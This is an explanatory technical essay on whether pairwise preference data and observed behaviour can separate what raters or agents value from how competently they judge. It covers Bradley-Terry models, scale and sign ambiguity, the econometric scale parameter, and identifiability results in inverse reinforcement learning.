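# When preference data can separate what raters value from how well they judge

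## Preference data, rater competence and what "identifiable" means

Each entry in a pairwise preference dataset contains a context (usually a question or an instruction to an AI system), two responses to it, and a label showing which response a rater preferred. The rater can be a person or an AI model. Each label depends on both what the rater values and how well the rater judges, and the dataset does not record these separately.

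Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater prefers the second answer. The rater may have cared about getting the name right, liked the caution, or just liked longer answers. Or the rater may have had no idea who the president was and guessed.

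Developers put up with this vagueness because comparisons are easy to give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a rater may be sure which of two answers is better without knowing whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

The main use of such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI systems to behave as people want. Developers start with a language model already trained on good example answers. They ask raters to compare pairs of its answers, then fit a second model, the reward model, that gives preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the same assumption about how choices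 relate to rewards. With either method, a mistake about what the raters value carries over into the finished system.

### From reward to choice

Reward, in what follows, means a number for each option that stands for how much the rater values it. Nobody observes this number. Working back to it from choices requires a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the reward gap, r_A − r_B:

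P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, used here as the link function, which turns a reward gap into a probability of choice. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, the gap equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing A (the chance of A divided by the chance of B). Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Since the formula uses only gaps, adding 5 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data can reveal only differences between rewards.

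This formula has no room for a rater who judges well or badly. The common repair is a multiplier on the gap:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

β is the competence parameter, which other authors call the rationality coefficient or treat as a measure of attention. At β = 0, the rater picks either option with equal probability. As β grows, the rater picks the higher-reward option more reliably. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that most earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a convenient value.

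Most authors also restrict β to zero or above, though the algebra doesn't require it. A negative β describes a rater who tends to choose the option they value less, for example because they misread the instructions and have been marking the worse answer.

### One percentage, many explanations

Suppose a rater chooses between A and B many times and picks A 73% of the time. The log-odds of 73% is 1, so the percentage determines only the product of β and the gap, which must equal 1.

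| Reward gap (A minus B) | β | β × gap | Chance of choosing A | Option the rater values more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | A, by twice as much |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 73% | B |

A gap of 10 with β = 0.1 would fit the choices equally well. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general version using Fisher information, which measures how sharply an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. With two unknowns, the gap and β, the information is a two-by-two matrix, and for a single pair of options its rank is at most one. The choices therefore determine the product of the gap and β, but not either value separately.

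The same ambiguity affects pairs on which raters split evenly. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50–50 split when two answers are equally good. But raters can also split evenly when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading and they fail to notice, in which case the quality gap is large but β is near zero. Xing calls the first kind of comparison hard because the answers are close, and the second hard because the flaw is hidden. A developer who fits the plain Bradley-Terry model treats both as ties, even though the hidden flaws are often the ones a safety team most wants to find.

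### Identification and shortage of data

Economists distinguish problems of identification from problems of statistics. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, traces this distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 imagined knowing the exact probability distribution that generates the data, rather than having only a finite sample. Whatever would remain unknown even then is a problem of identification, while uncertainty that comes only from having a finite sample is a problem of statistics.

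A quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the data fixes it uniquely. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same distribution. A function of the unknowns is therefore identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent explanations (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008, *Identification*). The three rows of the table are observationally equivalent. β × gap equals 1 in each row, so it is identifiable, but the gap itself is not, because it is 1, 2 or −1 depending on the row.

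With 100 choices, a share of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 82%, which puts β × gap between about 0.6 and 1.5. With 10,000 choices, the range for the product narrows to about 0.95 to 1.05. With unlimited choices, it narrows to exactly 1, but every row of the table still fits the data.

Low competence can cause either problem, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose the analyst knows β and wants to learn only whether the gap is +δ or −δ. Xing proves that the number of choices needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(β²δ²) when βδ is small, so halving β roughly quadruples this minimum. Collecting more choices solves that problem, but it cannot reveal the size of the gap when the analyst does not know β. Manski (2022) says in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can help then.

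A quantity that is not identified can still be partially identified, which means that the data and the assumptions together confine it to a set smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point. In the 73% example, if we assume that β lies between 0.5 and 2, the gap must also lie between 0.5 and 2. If we assume only that β is positive, we can conclude that the rater values A more, but not by how much. With no assumption about β, the gap could be any number except zero.

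Stronger assumptions give a more precise answer but make it less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Assuming a positive β seems safe for most raters on everyday questions, but it is much less safe on questions that people reliably get wrong.

### Noise, bias and false belief

β is one number, and raters go wrong in more than one way.

β was designed to account for random errors, such as those a rater makes when tired, rushed or clicking the wrong button. These errors go in both directions, and as long as β is above zero, the rater still picks the better option more than half the time. With enough choices, the noise averages out.

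Systematic bias pushes choices in the same direction every time, so asking more people the same question doesn't remove the error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

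A bias of this sort often acts more like an extra term added to β × gap than like a smaller β. Suppose a rater with β = 1 values B more than A by 1, but A is longer and the rater's lean towards long answers adds 2 in its favour. The log-odds of picking A are then −1 + 2 = 1, so the rater picks A 73% of the time. Xing shows that when each option carries its own fixed amount of such a lean, and β is the same for every pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices perfectly, with the lean included in the fitted reward. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the bias is absent.

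A rater with a false belief may have sensible values and reason well from them, but starts from wrong facts. In the PRISM example, a rater who cares only about accuracy but thinks Zuma is still president will mark the wrong answer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses small simulated worlds in which someone walks to a place to eat. In one, the walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The walker may be avoiding a tempting donut shop on the short route, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop had closed. The path is the same in both cases, so favouring one explanation requires an assumption about what the walker knew. Unlike a false belief, a bias can persist even when the rater has perfect information.

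### Consistency is not correctness

Without outside knowledge of the reward, an estimate of β measures at most how consistent the rater is, not how well the rater judges.

A rater who answers 100 questions like the Linda problem and picks the wrong answer 95 times has log-odds of about 2.9 in favour of the wrong answer. An analyst who sees only the choices and assumes that β is positive will conclude that this rater strongly values the chosen answers and is very dependable. An analyst who knows the right answers, and sets the value gap in their favour at 1, would put β at −2.9. A second rater who gets such questions right 73% of the time looks much noisier than the first. A developer who kept the raters who looked reliable and dropped the noisy ones would keep the first rater and lose the second, who is right far more often.

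β can measure correctness once somebody knows the reward independently of the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states the requirement plainly: without a calibration reward function, meaning a reward that the analyst already knows, β is not identifiable. Ghosal and colleagues therefore give people a known reward, ask them to answer according to it, and estimate β from the results.

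Perception experiments offer another case, because the experimenter sets the right answer. Xing reanalyses one in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The estimated β ran from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. At a gap of one unit, ignoring any bias toward one side, the first would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the second about 94%. Someone who saw only these choices and assumed β = 1 for everyone would have concluded that some participants faced gaps six times as large as others did, even though the bars were the same. Differences among raters of text could be larger or smaller than those among people judging angles.

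Horter and colleagues try to bring in outside knowledge with less effort. An AI judge estimates how likely it is that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias, and their method lowers β for that choice accordingly. In their main tests, three of every four training labels favoured the biased answer, yet models trained with the correction picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. Because their formula keeps β between 0 and 1, it can reduce the influence of a wrong choice but cannot treat that choice as evidence for the other answer. The knowledge of what counts as biased comes from the AI judge and from test questions with known correct answers, not from the choices.

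### Predicting choices and finding the reward

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the data are for. It is harmless if the aim is to predict what raters will choose, for instance to forecast which of two chatbots people will prefer, because observationally equivalent explanations give the same predictions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, argue that a preference dataset encodes precisely the probability of each choice. They prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model recovers those probabilities, for the pairs that occur in the data, whenever some set of rewards can reproduce them. The guarantee covers raters who keep choosing as they did before. If somebody corrects the misread instructions, the rater in the third row of the table will switch to B while the other two keep choosing A.

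The other aim is to find the reward and act on it. RLHF has this aim, even though developers fit the reward model by how well it predicts choices. Mistaking a reward gap of 2 for a gap of 1 is a mild error that mostly affects how strongly training changes the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal end point of RLHF in which halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drift, which developers choose anyway. Mistaking a gap of −1 for a gap of 1 is worse, because training then moves the system towards answers that the rater values less. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well, but a system that treated the prediction as what the person values would keep buying them cigarettes.

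Paul Christiano, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers the extreme case of an AI system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do in every situation. The system can predict the human perfectly, but this leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Doing better than the human requires a model of which actions were mistakes, and more accurate prediction does not help in choosing one. Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but he doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city.

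## What one rater's choices reveal

For a single pair of options, choices determine only β × gap. More options help because one set of rewards must then fit several percentages at once. How much they help depends on what the analyst assumes about β and the link function.

Suppose one rater compares three answers, A, B and C, so many times that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly. The rater picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 88% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. The log-odds are about 1, 2 and 3, which are the differences between rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so these rewards produce the rater's choice probabilities under the logistic link with β = 1.

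### Shift, scale and sign

Write F for the link function, so that the chance of choosing i over j is F(β(r_i − r_j)). Three changes to the rewards leave every probability as it was:

- Add a constant c to every reward. It cancels, because (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j.
- Multiply every reward by a positive number k and divide β by k. The product stays the same, because (β/k)(k·r_i − k·r_j) = β(r_i − r_j).
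- Reverse the sign of every reward and of β. The two minus signs cancel.

So rewards of 13, 12 and 10 with β = 1 fit this rater's choices as well as 3, 2 and 0 do, and so do 30, 20 and 0 with β = 0.1, and −3, −2 and 0 with β = −1. The shift is harmless because only comparisons between answers matter. The change of scale matters only for some purposes. The change of sign is the most dangerous because it makes C the answer the rater values most.

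Analysts usually rule out the sign change by assuming that β is positive. The table shows how much they can learn under that assumption and under weaker ones. Because shift and scale are arbitrary, the table sets A at 1 and C at 0 wherever the choices show that the rater values A more than C, then shows what can be learned about where B lies.

| Assumption | What the choices determine | Position of B |
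|---|---|---|
| Known link, same positive β for every pair | Reward gaps, up to one common factor | 0.67 |
| Unknown increasing link, same for every pair | The order of the gaps | Between 0.5 and 1 (0.67 with a rich enough set of options) |
| Positive β that varies by pair | The ranking of the options | Between 0 and 1 |
| β of either sign that varies by pair | Nothing about the ranking or the gaps | Anywhere, and A may rank below C |

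### Known link, constant positive β

With the logistic link, the log-odds for each pair equal β times the gap in reward. Dividing one pair's log-odds by another's cancels β, so the gap between B and C must be twice the gap between A and B, which puts B two-thirds of the way from C to A. The scale of the rewards stays unknown, because multiplying them all by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

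The rater's choices can show that these assumptions are wrong. If they hold, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C, as they do here (1 + 2 = 3). If the rater had picked A over C only 90% of the time, the log-odds for A over C would have been 2.2, and no set of rewards would have fitted all three pairs.

A failure doesn't show which assumption is wrong, though. Some analysts use the probit link, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. It converts the same three percentages to 0.62, 1.18 and 1.67, and the first two add up to 1.80 rather than 1.67. An analyst who took the probit link for granted would wrongly conclude that this rater's β changes from pair to pair.

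### Unknown link, the same for every pair

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) observes that most preference-based training methods take the link F as known. If the analyst assumes only that F is increasing, β is no longer a separate unknown, because F(β × gap) is itself an increasing function of the gap.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, built a theory of measurement on this basis. They looked for rewards (which they called utilities) such that a person picks a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when the reward gap between a and b is at least as large as the gap between c and d. For our rater, 88% is more than 73%, so B's reward is further from C's than from A's. B's reward therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.

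Three options cannot narrow B's value further. If B is 0.9, the gaps are 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and the corresponding percentages are 73, 88 and 95. The percentages rise with the gaps, so some increasing curve passes through all three points. The same is true if B is 0.51.

Adding more answers narrows the range of possible values for B. Suppose the analyst finds an answer M such that the rater picks A over M exactly as often as M over C. Whatever the curve, the gap in value between A and M then equals the gap between M and C, so M sits at 0.5. An answer midway between M and A sits at 0.75, and the rater picks it over B more than half the time, so B lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each new midpoint halves the range, and ten of them locate B to within 0.001.

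Davidson and Marschak's theorem requires a midpoint between every two options and two further conditions that rule out gaps in the scale. It also requires that whenever a beats b at least as often as c beats d, a beats c at least as often as b beats d, which follows from rearranging a − b ≥ c − d into a − c ≥ b − d. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, reached a similar result with a different richness condition. If one option beats a with probability at least q and another beats a with probability at most q, some option must beat a with probability exactly q. Under either set of conditions, the rewards form an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, with only the zero and the unit left to choose.

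This result went against part of the doctrine that Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call ordinalism, namely that choices show only how a person orders the options. The extra information comes from the rater's inconsistency, so a rater who never makes a mistake reveals only the ranking, not the size of the gaps between options. For example, someone might always take six cents over five and always take a far larger sum over nothing. Both choices then have a probability of 100%, but Davidson and Marschak thought it absurd to conclude that the two gaps are equal. They therefore required every choice probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

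Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how the many questions in a language model's preference dataset can substitute for midpoints, which the dataset won't contain for every pair of answers to a question. Suppose two sets of rewards fit the same choices, each with its own link. The gaps between rewards in one set must then be an increasing function m of the gaps in the other. Gaps add up along a chain from A to B to C, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). An increasing function with this property can only multiply by a constant.

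The argument needs at least three possible answers and enough variety for the equation to hold across the whole range of gaps. It then recovers the rewards up to a separate shift for each question and one positive factor shared by all questions. We can combine information across questions only because they share a link, and therefore a β. That condition fails for a rater who judges poems well and proofs badly.

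### Positive β that varies by pair

There is good evidence that β varies even within one simple task. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) recounts an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. For the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when they were not. If the gap is the difference in area and the link is logistic, β was about two and a half times as high for the similar shapes. Raters probably also find two drafts of one answer easier to compare than two answers that take different approaches.

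The inmates' choices between rectangles also violate strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that any constant β implies, whatever the link. If a rater picks i over j and j over k at least half the time each, the rater must pick i over k at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The inmates picked the large rectangle over a similar smaller one 85% of the time, and split evenly between that smaller one and a differently shaped one of equal area. They should then have picked the large rectangle over the differently shaped one at least 85% of the time, but they picked it 67% of the time. He and Natenzon report the same kind of violation among students choosing lotteries and female frogs choosing mates.

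If β can take any positive value for each pair, the choices determine only the ranking. A positive β means that the rater picks the more valued option more than half the time, so the choices reveal the order. Any rewards in that order fit the choices if each β equals the pair's log-odds divided by its reward gap. With B at 0.99, for example, β is 100 for A against B, about 2 for B against C and 3 for A against C. With B at 0.01, the β values are about 1, 200 and 3. Both versions reproduce the rater's percentages exactly.

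Limits on how β varies let a rater's choices reveal some of what they otherwise couldn't. In He and Natenzon's model, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the gap in value divided by a distance that represents how hard the two are to compare, so β is one over the distance. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance from A to B can't be longer than the distance through C.

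If we again assume the logistic link, each distance is the gap divided by the log-odds. This gives 1 − B for the pair A and B, B/2 for B and C, and 1/3 for A and C. The inequality 1 − B ≤ B/2 + 1/3 means B is at least 0.44, and B/2 ≤ (1 − B) + 1/3 means it is at most 0.89. This range is much less precise than the single value 0.67, but narrower than the full range from 0 to 1.

### β of either sign that varies by pair

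Without the assumption that β is positive, the choices don't even determine the ranking of the answers. For any rewards with no two equal, dividing each pair's log-odds by its reward gap again gives a β that fits. Rewards of 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C give β = −0.5 for A against B, 2 for B against C and −3 for A against C. B is now the best answer and A the worst, but the percentages are the same. All six possible rankings can be fitted this way, and the choices rule out only exact ties in reward.

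This model would also fit a rater who usually picked A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that is impossible for any positive β. Because the model can fit any pattern of choices, the analyst can't learn anything about the ranking from the choices.

If β has the same unknown sign on every question, the rater's choices fit only two rankings, the apparent one and its exact reverse, and one comparison with a known right answer shows which is correct. If the rater judges soundly on some questions but holds misconceptions on others, the sign varies, and a known answer to one question does not help with the others.

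### The scale parameter in the econometrics of choice

Economists who study how people choose products and travel routes have argued about the scale ambiguity for decades. In their standard model, a person's utility for a route is the sum of its attributes, such as time and cost, each multiplied by a taste coefficient, plus a random error. A scale parameter, which is larger when the error is smaller, multiplies every taste coefficient and plays the role of β.

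Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that the unit of the utility scale is inversely related to the error variance. If every coefficient is twice as large in one survey as in another, people in the first survey may care twice as much about everything, or they may answer more consistently. The ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient gives the money value of an hour saved, and it is the same in both cases.

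Later researchers tried to separate scale from tastes statistically by letting both vary at random across people. The best-known attempt is the model in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), by Denzil Fiebig and colleagues. Hess and Rose (2012) concluded in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that such models cannot separate the two.

The data were 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in time and cost. In the first model, tastes followed correlated normal distributions. Adding a random scale with a lognormal distribution raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 307 units for one extra parameter. Earlier authors would have taken this as proof of differences in scale.

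Hess and Rose then gave the tastes lognormal distributions too. The product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so a separate scale parameter could no longer add a new shape. The gain fell to less than 3 units, which they attributed to simulation error. The large gain in the first comparison could therefore have come from a more flexible distribution rather than differences in scale.

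*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) extends the point to all mixed logit models. Suppose appliance buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to low-interest loans, with a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers may choose less noisily, which makes all their coefficients larger. Some may like every kind of financial incentive, while others dislike debt and want only the rebate. The data can't show how much each of these contributes to the 0.3. A model that attributes all correlation to scale will estimate a scale effect whatever the real cause.

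None of these authors denies that people differ in scale. Hess and Rose advise researchers to explain such differences with observed facts about the person or the task, or with separate measurements, but warn that even these may capture something other than scale. The warning also applies to raters. A developer might assume that quick answers are careless and give them a low β, but *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a sign of strong preference, which would mean a large reward gap.

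### When the missing scale matters

A developer needs only the ranking to pick the best of several answers, but decisions under risk require more information. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system that must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre.

In our example, suppose the developer compares gambles by expected reward and must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, the gamble is worth 0.5. The order of the gaps shows that B is worth more than that, so B is the better choice. The ranking alone would not settle this. If the chance of A rises to 80%, the gamble is worth 0.8. The developer then needs the ratio of the gaps, which puts B at 0.67, so the gamble is better. The common factor doesn't affect either choice because it multiplies the value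 of both options.

A rater's competence, β, does matter when a developer adds up rewards from different raters. Suppose one rater values A over B by 1 and has β = 2, while another values B over A by 3 and has β = 0.5. A developer who assumes β = 1 for both will infer gaps of 2 in favour of A and 1.5 in favour of B, and choose A. The true total favours B by 2, though even this total assumes that the two raters' rewards share a unit, which the developer cannot establish from their choices. A ranking can be reversed in the same way with only one rater, if that rater is more competent on some topics than others.

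Scale also matters when a developer weighs reward against a penalty, as RLHF does. Liu and colleagues write the aim of training as the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The probabilities that best meet this aim are

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

where π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to question x. Only the ratio of r to τ appears, which is why doubling the reward amounts to halving the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, and τ = 1. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the trained model gives A 71% of the time. With rewards of 6, 4 and 0, it gives A 88% of the time, even though both sets fit the rater's choices equally well.

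A developer can avoid this by fixing how far the model may move on average instead of fixing τ. Kallus shows that the common factor then cancels, because doubling every reward also doubles the value of τ that keeps the model within its limit. Factors that differ between questions do not cancel. If a rater has a higher β on poetry than on medicine, the fitted gaps for poetry are too large relative to those for medicine, and training uses too much of the permitted movement on poems.

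## Inferring reward from behaviour, with a known and an unknown decision rule

Researchers tried to infer what people value from what they do long before anyone trained chatbots on preference data. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst watches someone act and tries to infer the reward behind the actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. According to a review of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted models of how humans and animals learn, and a way to give an artificial agent a reward that would make it behave well.

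IRL usually deals with behaviour over time. In each situation, or state, the person takes an action, which earns some reward and leads to another state, often partly by chance. A reward t steps away counts only γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The person's policy is what they do in every state. A rater comparing two answers is the simplest case, with one state (the question and its two answers), two possible actions and nothing afterwards. When behaviour spans several steps, people also choose actions for where they lead, so the analyst has to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what follows.

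The analyst also has to know or assume the planner, which is the decision rule the person uses to turn rewards into actions. If the analyst knows the planner, some ambiguity about the reward remains, but it has an exact mathematical description and extra observations can reduce it. If the analyst doesn't know the planner, behaviour alone rules out no reward.

### What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

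Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much unlimited data would reveal under three common planners:

- An optimal person always takes an action with the highest long-run value, meaning the reward now plus the discounted rewards to expect later.
- A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × long-run value). With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model with long-run value in place of reward.
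- A maximum-entropy person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which favours plans that don't depend on getting every step right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes, where one missed connection would cost more time than the route saves.

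Two kinds of change to the reward do not affect Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy behaviour. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a walker can pass through a park on the way to work. Let Φ be 10 in the park and 0 elsewhere. Entering the park now adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The two amounts cancel, so the walker has no reason to change route.

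The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose a bus gets its passengers to work late half the time. A passenger who values being on time at 4 and being late at 0 expects a reward of 2 from taking the bus, and so does a passenger who values being on time at 0 and being late at 4. If the two passengers are alike in every other way, they will take the bus equally often.

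Skalse and colleagues prove that if the analyst knows β, these two changes, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve the behaviour. If β is unknown, the behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward either, just as pairwise choices don't.

Optimal behaviour reveals less. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

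(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of rewards, and P_π and P_a are tables of the chances of moving between states under π and under action a. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values, so the condition requires that switching to a never leads to better states on average. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every action is then equally good. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by assuming that when several actions are tied for best, an optimal person takes each of them some of the time. Even then, the analyst learns only which actions are best, not how much better they are.

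For maximum-entropy behaviour, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure the ambiguity by counting. They let the reward depend on the state and the action but not on the outcome, so there is nothing to move between outcomes. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to 1, so each state supplies three independent numbers, or 30 altogether. The missing ten numbers are the long-run values of the ten states. Cao and colleagues prove that any values v will fit the behaviour, each with its own reward function:

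f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the chance of moving to s′, the sum runs over all the states s′, and λ is 1/β. With only one state, one number is missing, and it is the familiar constant that anyone can add to every reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to environments with infinitely many states.

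Comparisons of behaviour can reveal more about reward than the behaviour itself. Suppose a rater compares pairs of clips of a robot and follows the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, where a clip's reward is the discounted sum of the rewards of its steps. Skalse and colleagues show that if the rater compares clips of every length from every starting point, the choices determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The choices even reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, because adding 5 to each step raises the total for a ten-step clip more than for a two-step one. If the rater sees only complete runs from the start, the reward can be determined only up to some potential shaping. Both results require exact choice probabilities and noise of exactly the logistic form, and a rater who made no errors would reveal less.

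### Using the reward in a new environment

The ambiguity is harmless if the developer uses the inferred reward in the environment where the behaviour took place. Skalse and Abate show that all the rewards that fit the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person rank the policies in that environment in the same order. The rewards that fit the behaviour of an optimal person (one who takes each of the best actions some of the time) at least agree on which policies are best.

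The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If a new bus is always on time, one of our two passengers expects 4 from it and the other expects 0. Even a small change can have a large effect. A passenger who values on-time arrival at 1,000 and late arrival at −996 would also expect 2 from the old bus, but about 22 if the chance of being on time rose from 50% to 51%. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. With γ at 0.8 instead of 0.9, entering the park still adds 9, but leaving it subtracts only 8 after discounting, so the shaped reward creates a new incentive to make the detour.

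Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the change is. Some rewards that fit the old behaviour differ in the new environment by as much as the paper's distance measure allows. The result for changed transition probabilities depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome, as it does for the bus passengers.

Developers often want a reward because they plan to use it in a new setting. Cao and colleagues quote the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model of their past behaviour won't predict how they respond to a new policy. Some researchers settle for less than the exact reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, the goal is a reward that would lead a player to respond to others in roughly the same way as the true one.

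### Watching the same person in several environments

Explanations of a person's behaviour that make the same predictions in one environment can make different predictions in another, so watching the person in both can help to tell them apart. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid of squares that always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a little value on square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. If an experimenter adds walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y, then it must value y too.

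Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental because a better experiment removes it. They distinguish it from representational ambiguity, the free choice of the reward's shift and scale, which no experiment can remove.

If experimenters could build any environment, they would need only a few to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. Then, in every other state, it offers a choice between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent takes the gamble at even odds, the state's reward is at most halfway between the worst and the best, so the next gamble offers a 25% chance of the best state. Each round halves the range in which the reward could lie, and one environment can hold a gamble for every state, so ten rounds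 locate all the rewards to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real experimenters have less freedom. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze was still off by an average of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most.

Two environments are often enough to infer the reward of a person who follows a maximum-entropy decision rule, because the person's choice frequencies reveal how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. Cao and colleagues require the reward to be the same in both environments and the discount factor or the transition probabilities to differ. Each action in each state then gives one equation linking the unknown state values in the two environments. With 10 states and 4 actions,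 there are 40 equations for 20 unknowns, which usually determine the reward up to a constant.

The method fails if potential shaping in one environment and different potential shaping in the other can produce the same altered reward, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. That altered reward would fit both sets of behaviour. If the two environments are nearly the same, the equations may have a unique solution that is useless in practice, because small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

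All of these results assume that the decision rule is known. Amin and Singh, for example, assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment. An agent that always did what was worst by its own reward would look like a perfect optimiser of the opposite reward in every one of their experiments.

### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst can learn without knowing the planner. They assume the analyst has the best possible behavioural data, which is complete knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. The AI system that Christiano imagined has the same advantage, in the form of a full table of human behaviour.

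An explanation of the behaviour is a pair (p, R). R is a reward for each action in each state, and the planner p is any function that takes in a reward and gives out a policy. The pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p that can produce π at all, there is a reward R such that p(R) = π.

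The first part is true because the planner p that outputs π for every reward satisfies p(R) = π for any R. The second part is true by definition, since a planner that can produce π must do so for some reward. Behaviour therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only planners that could never have produced it.

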